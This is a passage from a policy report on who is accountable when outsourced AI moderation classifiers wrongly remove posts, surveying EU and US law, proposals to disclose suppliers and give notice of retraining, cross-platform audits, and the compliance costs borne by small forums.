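| Statement of reasons | All that host users' content | Whether the platform used automation |
| Complaints and dispute settlement | All but small ones | Nothing that the DSA requires |
| Yearly report | All but small ones | The tools' purpose and accuracy, without names |
| Risk assessment and audit | The largest | Faults that appear on that platform |
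| Researchers' access | The largest | Data that the platform can obtain |
| Investigation by the Commission or a national regulator | All, for the duties that apply to them | Any information relevant to the suspected breach |

### Whether the supplier owes Leila anything

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates "intermediary services", which transmit or store information for their users, and defines moderation as an activity of those services. A company that only sells moderation scores to a platform therefore has no moderation duties under the Act. Google and Meta have duties as the owners of YouTube and Facebook, but those duties don't extend to users of an unrelated network that uses their models.

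Wisniak argues that using outside models makes it less clear who should correct an error. A platform with its own model can change the model or its training data, while one that uses a supplier's model may have to ask the supplier to do so. The network is still legally required to answer Leila's complaint, whoever made the classifier.

The United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights set a broader standard, under which a company's responsibility depends on whether it caused a harm, contributed to it or is only linked to it through its products. A supplier that recommended a threshold for Arabic without testing it would seem to have contributed to the mistaken removal. A supplier that warned customers not to rely on its Arabic scores could more plausibly argue that it was only linked to the removal. The principles are not binding, so Leila could not bring a court claim under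 them.

She might have other claims, for example under data protection law if the network processed her personal data unlawfully. But De Gregorio and Demková warn that the remedies in EU data protection law, the DSA and the AI Act overlap, which makes it unclear how people can use them.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training content, and give companies that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limits. A vendor that builds a hate-speech classifier on such a model should therefore receive some of the information it needs to test the classifier. A forum that buys the finished classifier deals with the vendor rather than the model developer, and the forum's users have no right to the information.

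The AI Act exempts developers of free and open general-purpose models from much of the required documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, which mainly concerns the most powerful models. Its duties for general-purpose models do not apply to narrow image classifiers. The Act also does not list moderation among the high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, that are subject to its strictest duties.

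The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The main changes include delaying the high-risk duties and giving the AI Office more powers (Morais Leitão, *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI*, 2026). None of the changes listed in the Morais Leitão article gives rights to people whose posts a classifier wrongly flags.

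Separate rules let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, with access to their source code if necessary (Sorainen, *European Legal Update*, 2026). The Commission could perhaps use this power to study how a widely used model treats political speech. But it would be enforcing the AI Act, and could not order a forum to restore a post.

### Competition law, switching rules and contracts

EU competition law prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. A regulator would first have to define the market and show that the supplier dominates it, which is difficult without data on market shares in moderation. Courts rarely force a company to keep supplying a product, and they usually require proof that customers cannot do without it. A platform would struggle to prove that it cannot do without Perspective, since many other classifiers are available.

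The Data Act, another EU law, makes it easier to leave cloud services. As adopted in 2023, it limits the notice a customer must give to two months and bans switching charges from January 2027. It probably covers a moderation endpoint sold as an online service, though this is untested. Leila's network could take its data and settings to a new supplier, but not the old classifier, so its moderators would have to choose new thresholds. The Act does not require a supplier to keep a service running.

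Contracts can be more precise. A platform could ask for 30 days' notice of any retraining, access to the old version during that time, and six months' notice of closure. Wisniak recommends that platforms also negotiate performance standards, audit rights and clear liability for harm. For instance, Leila's network might make the supplier reimburse dispute settlement fees when the classifier was at fault. The supplier would then have a financial reason to correct the classifier's treatment of Arabic.

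A hobby forum that accepts a free endpoint's standard terms has no such bargaining power. Even a good contract usually protects only the platform that signed it, so Leila normally could not enforce it.

### The United States

American law gives Leila no general right to an explanation or appeal. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted moderation. The Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts for its feeds as expression protected by the First Amendment, but sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts without a final ruling on whether the laws were valid.

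Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a person makes the kind of choice that the First Amendment protects when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool decides what is hateful. A platform that writes a detailed policy for a bought classifier could therefore have a stronger claim to protection than one that keeps the supplier's defaults, though the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

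Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also shields platforms from most lawsuits over the content they remove. One clause protects companies that provide the technical means to restrict objectionable material. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied it to Kaspersky, whose security software had blocked another company's programs. A company that supplies a moderation classifier could rely on the same clause, but in 2019 the court refused to extend it to filtering allegedly meant to harm a competitor.

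Even disclosure rules face constitutional limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. A rule that only required platforms to name their suppliers would be easier to defend, because they would be disclosing a fact rather than an opinion on a disputed subject.

European courts accept more regulation. Amazon argued that the DSA's extra duties violated its freedom of expression, among other rights. The EU's General Court agreed that the duty to offer recommendations without profiling restricted that freedom, but found the restriction proportionate. Amazon has appealed, according to Peers.

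### Naming suppliers and announcing changes

The simplest proposal is to require platforms to disclose who supplies their classifiers, which underlying models they use, and what share of removals each classifier triggers. Regulators could then calculate concentration among both suppliers and underlying models, and researchers could look for shared errors. Bluesky has disclosed that it relies on Hive, which suggests that naming suppliers is feasible.

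Disclosure could also help abusers, who could practise evading a known classifier before posting. An official wanting to suppress a story would learn which supplier to pressure. These objections are stronger against publishing exact versions and thresholds than against publishing suppliers' names. Platforms could name suppliers in their yearly reports and keep a log of versions for auditors, who could then work out why a post was removed on a particular day.

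Advance notice of changes would address the kind of silent retraining that Perspective's users experienced, but a law would have to define which changes require notice. It could require notice whenever an update alters more than 1% of verdicts on a fixed set of posts, though narrow changes could fall below that threshold. Requiring notice of every update would cover those changes but produce many trivial announcements.

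Suppliers sometimes need to update their systems quickly, for example when a new coded threat spreads. A rule could let them make the update first and explain it within a few days. Keeping the old version available would cost more, and platforms would have to weigh consistent verdicts against the risk of missing the new threat.

### Audits across platforms and impact assessments

An audit across platforms could measure how often they all wrongly remove the same posts, which no single platform's risk assessment captures. Auditors would collect permitted posts in several languages, run them through each platform's classifier at that platform's own threshold, and count the posts that every classifier rejects. A sample of 10,000 posts could be enough, because at the error rates in the earlier three-platform example, all three platforms would remove about one post if their errors were independent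 and about 250 if half their errors were shared.

The main difficulty is that platforms have different rules, so auditors need test posts that every platform allows. They also need secure access to systems that companies regard as trade secrets. If suppliers knew the test posts in advance, they could train their classifiers to pass, so auditors would have to keep some posts secret and replace them regularly.

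Auditing a supplier directly would avoid repeated work. If a full test costs €20,000 and 200 forums use the same classifier, separate audits would cost €4 million. Auditing the supplier once would cost €20,000, plus a cheaper check of each forum's threshold and appeals. Each forum would still need that check because a classifier that works well with a threshold of 0.95 may remove far too much at 0.6.

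Wisniak also wants model developers and platforms to carry out human rights impact assessments before deployment and throughout a system's life, with outside participation and public review. Developers can fairly object that they cannot predict how every forum will use a general model, but they can still test whether it confuses mourning with support for terrorism. A bigger danger is that companies write reassuring documents about themselves, which is why outside review matters.

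The Global Network Initiative summary adds that due diligence should be continuous and that platforms should publish model evaluations where possible. Participants wanted regulators to oversee systems without dictating decisions about content. Otherwise, a government that dislikes certain speech could use an audit to demand that a classifier flag more of it.

Some of these duties may not need a new law. Auditors already check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they made under the DSA's codes of conduct, including a code on hate speech brought into the DSA framework in 2025 (Compact, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). A future code could commit platforms to naming their AI suppliers, but joining would be voluntary and the audits would still not cover small platforms.

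### When compliance favours the largest suppliers

Each duty costs a small platform more, relative to its size, than it costs a large one. If Leila's network removes 2,000 posts a day, receives complaints about 3% of them and takes ten minutes to handle each complaint, its staff will spend ten hours a day on complaints. The network may want to buy a package that drafts statements of reasons, records appeals and produces the yearly report. A large supplier can offer one cheaply, but the network would then find it harder to leave that supplier.

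Duties on suppliers could also favor large firms over small ones. If testing and documentation cost €1 million a year, a supplier with 10,000 customers pays €100 for each, while one with 100 customers pays €10,000. The expense could drive out the small vendors that pluralism depends on. But a forum that can reuse its supplier's test results would have less testing to do itself.

Lawmakers could limit the heaviest duties to widely used classifiers. The number of posts a classifier processes would be a better measure than revenue, because a free classifier such as Perspective can be widely used. Smaller suppliers could follow a short standard template. Free tools such as ROOST's Coop could reduce the cost of handling complaints, but people would still have to read the complaints.

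Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion said that laws increasingly encourage companies to use AI for moderation but offer little guidance on using it responsibly. If a forum's volunteers cannot remove content by a short legal deadline, the forum has to buy or download a classifier. Wisniak therefore urges lawmakers not to require or reward automated moderation without human oversight.

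New rules can add to the burden even when they leave the DSA unchanged. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a separate law to protect children online. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes it as another layer on an already dense set of rules.

On December 4, 2026, the European Commission opened an evaluation of the DSA that it aims to finish by November 2027. According to its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, the evaluation will examine which services the DSA covers, how complaints and dispute settlement work, and how the DSA interacts with other laws. The announcement doesn't mention classifier suppliers, but anyone who wants them covered can argue for this until January 22, 2027.
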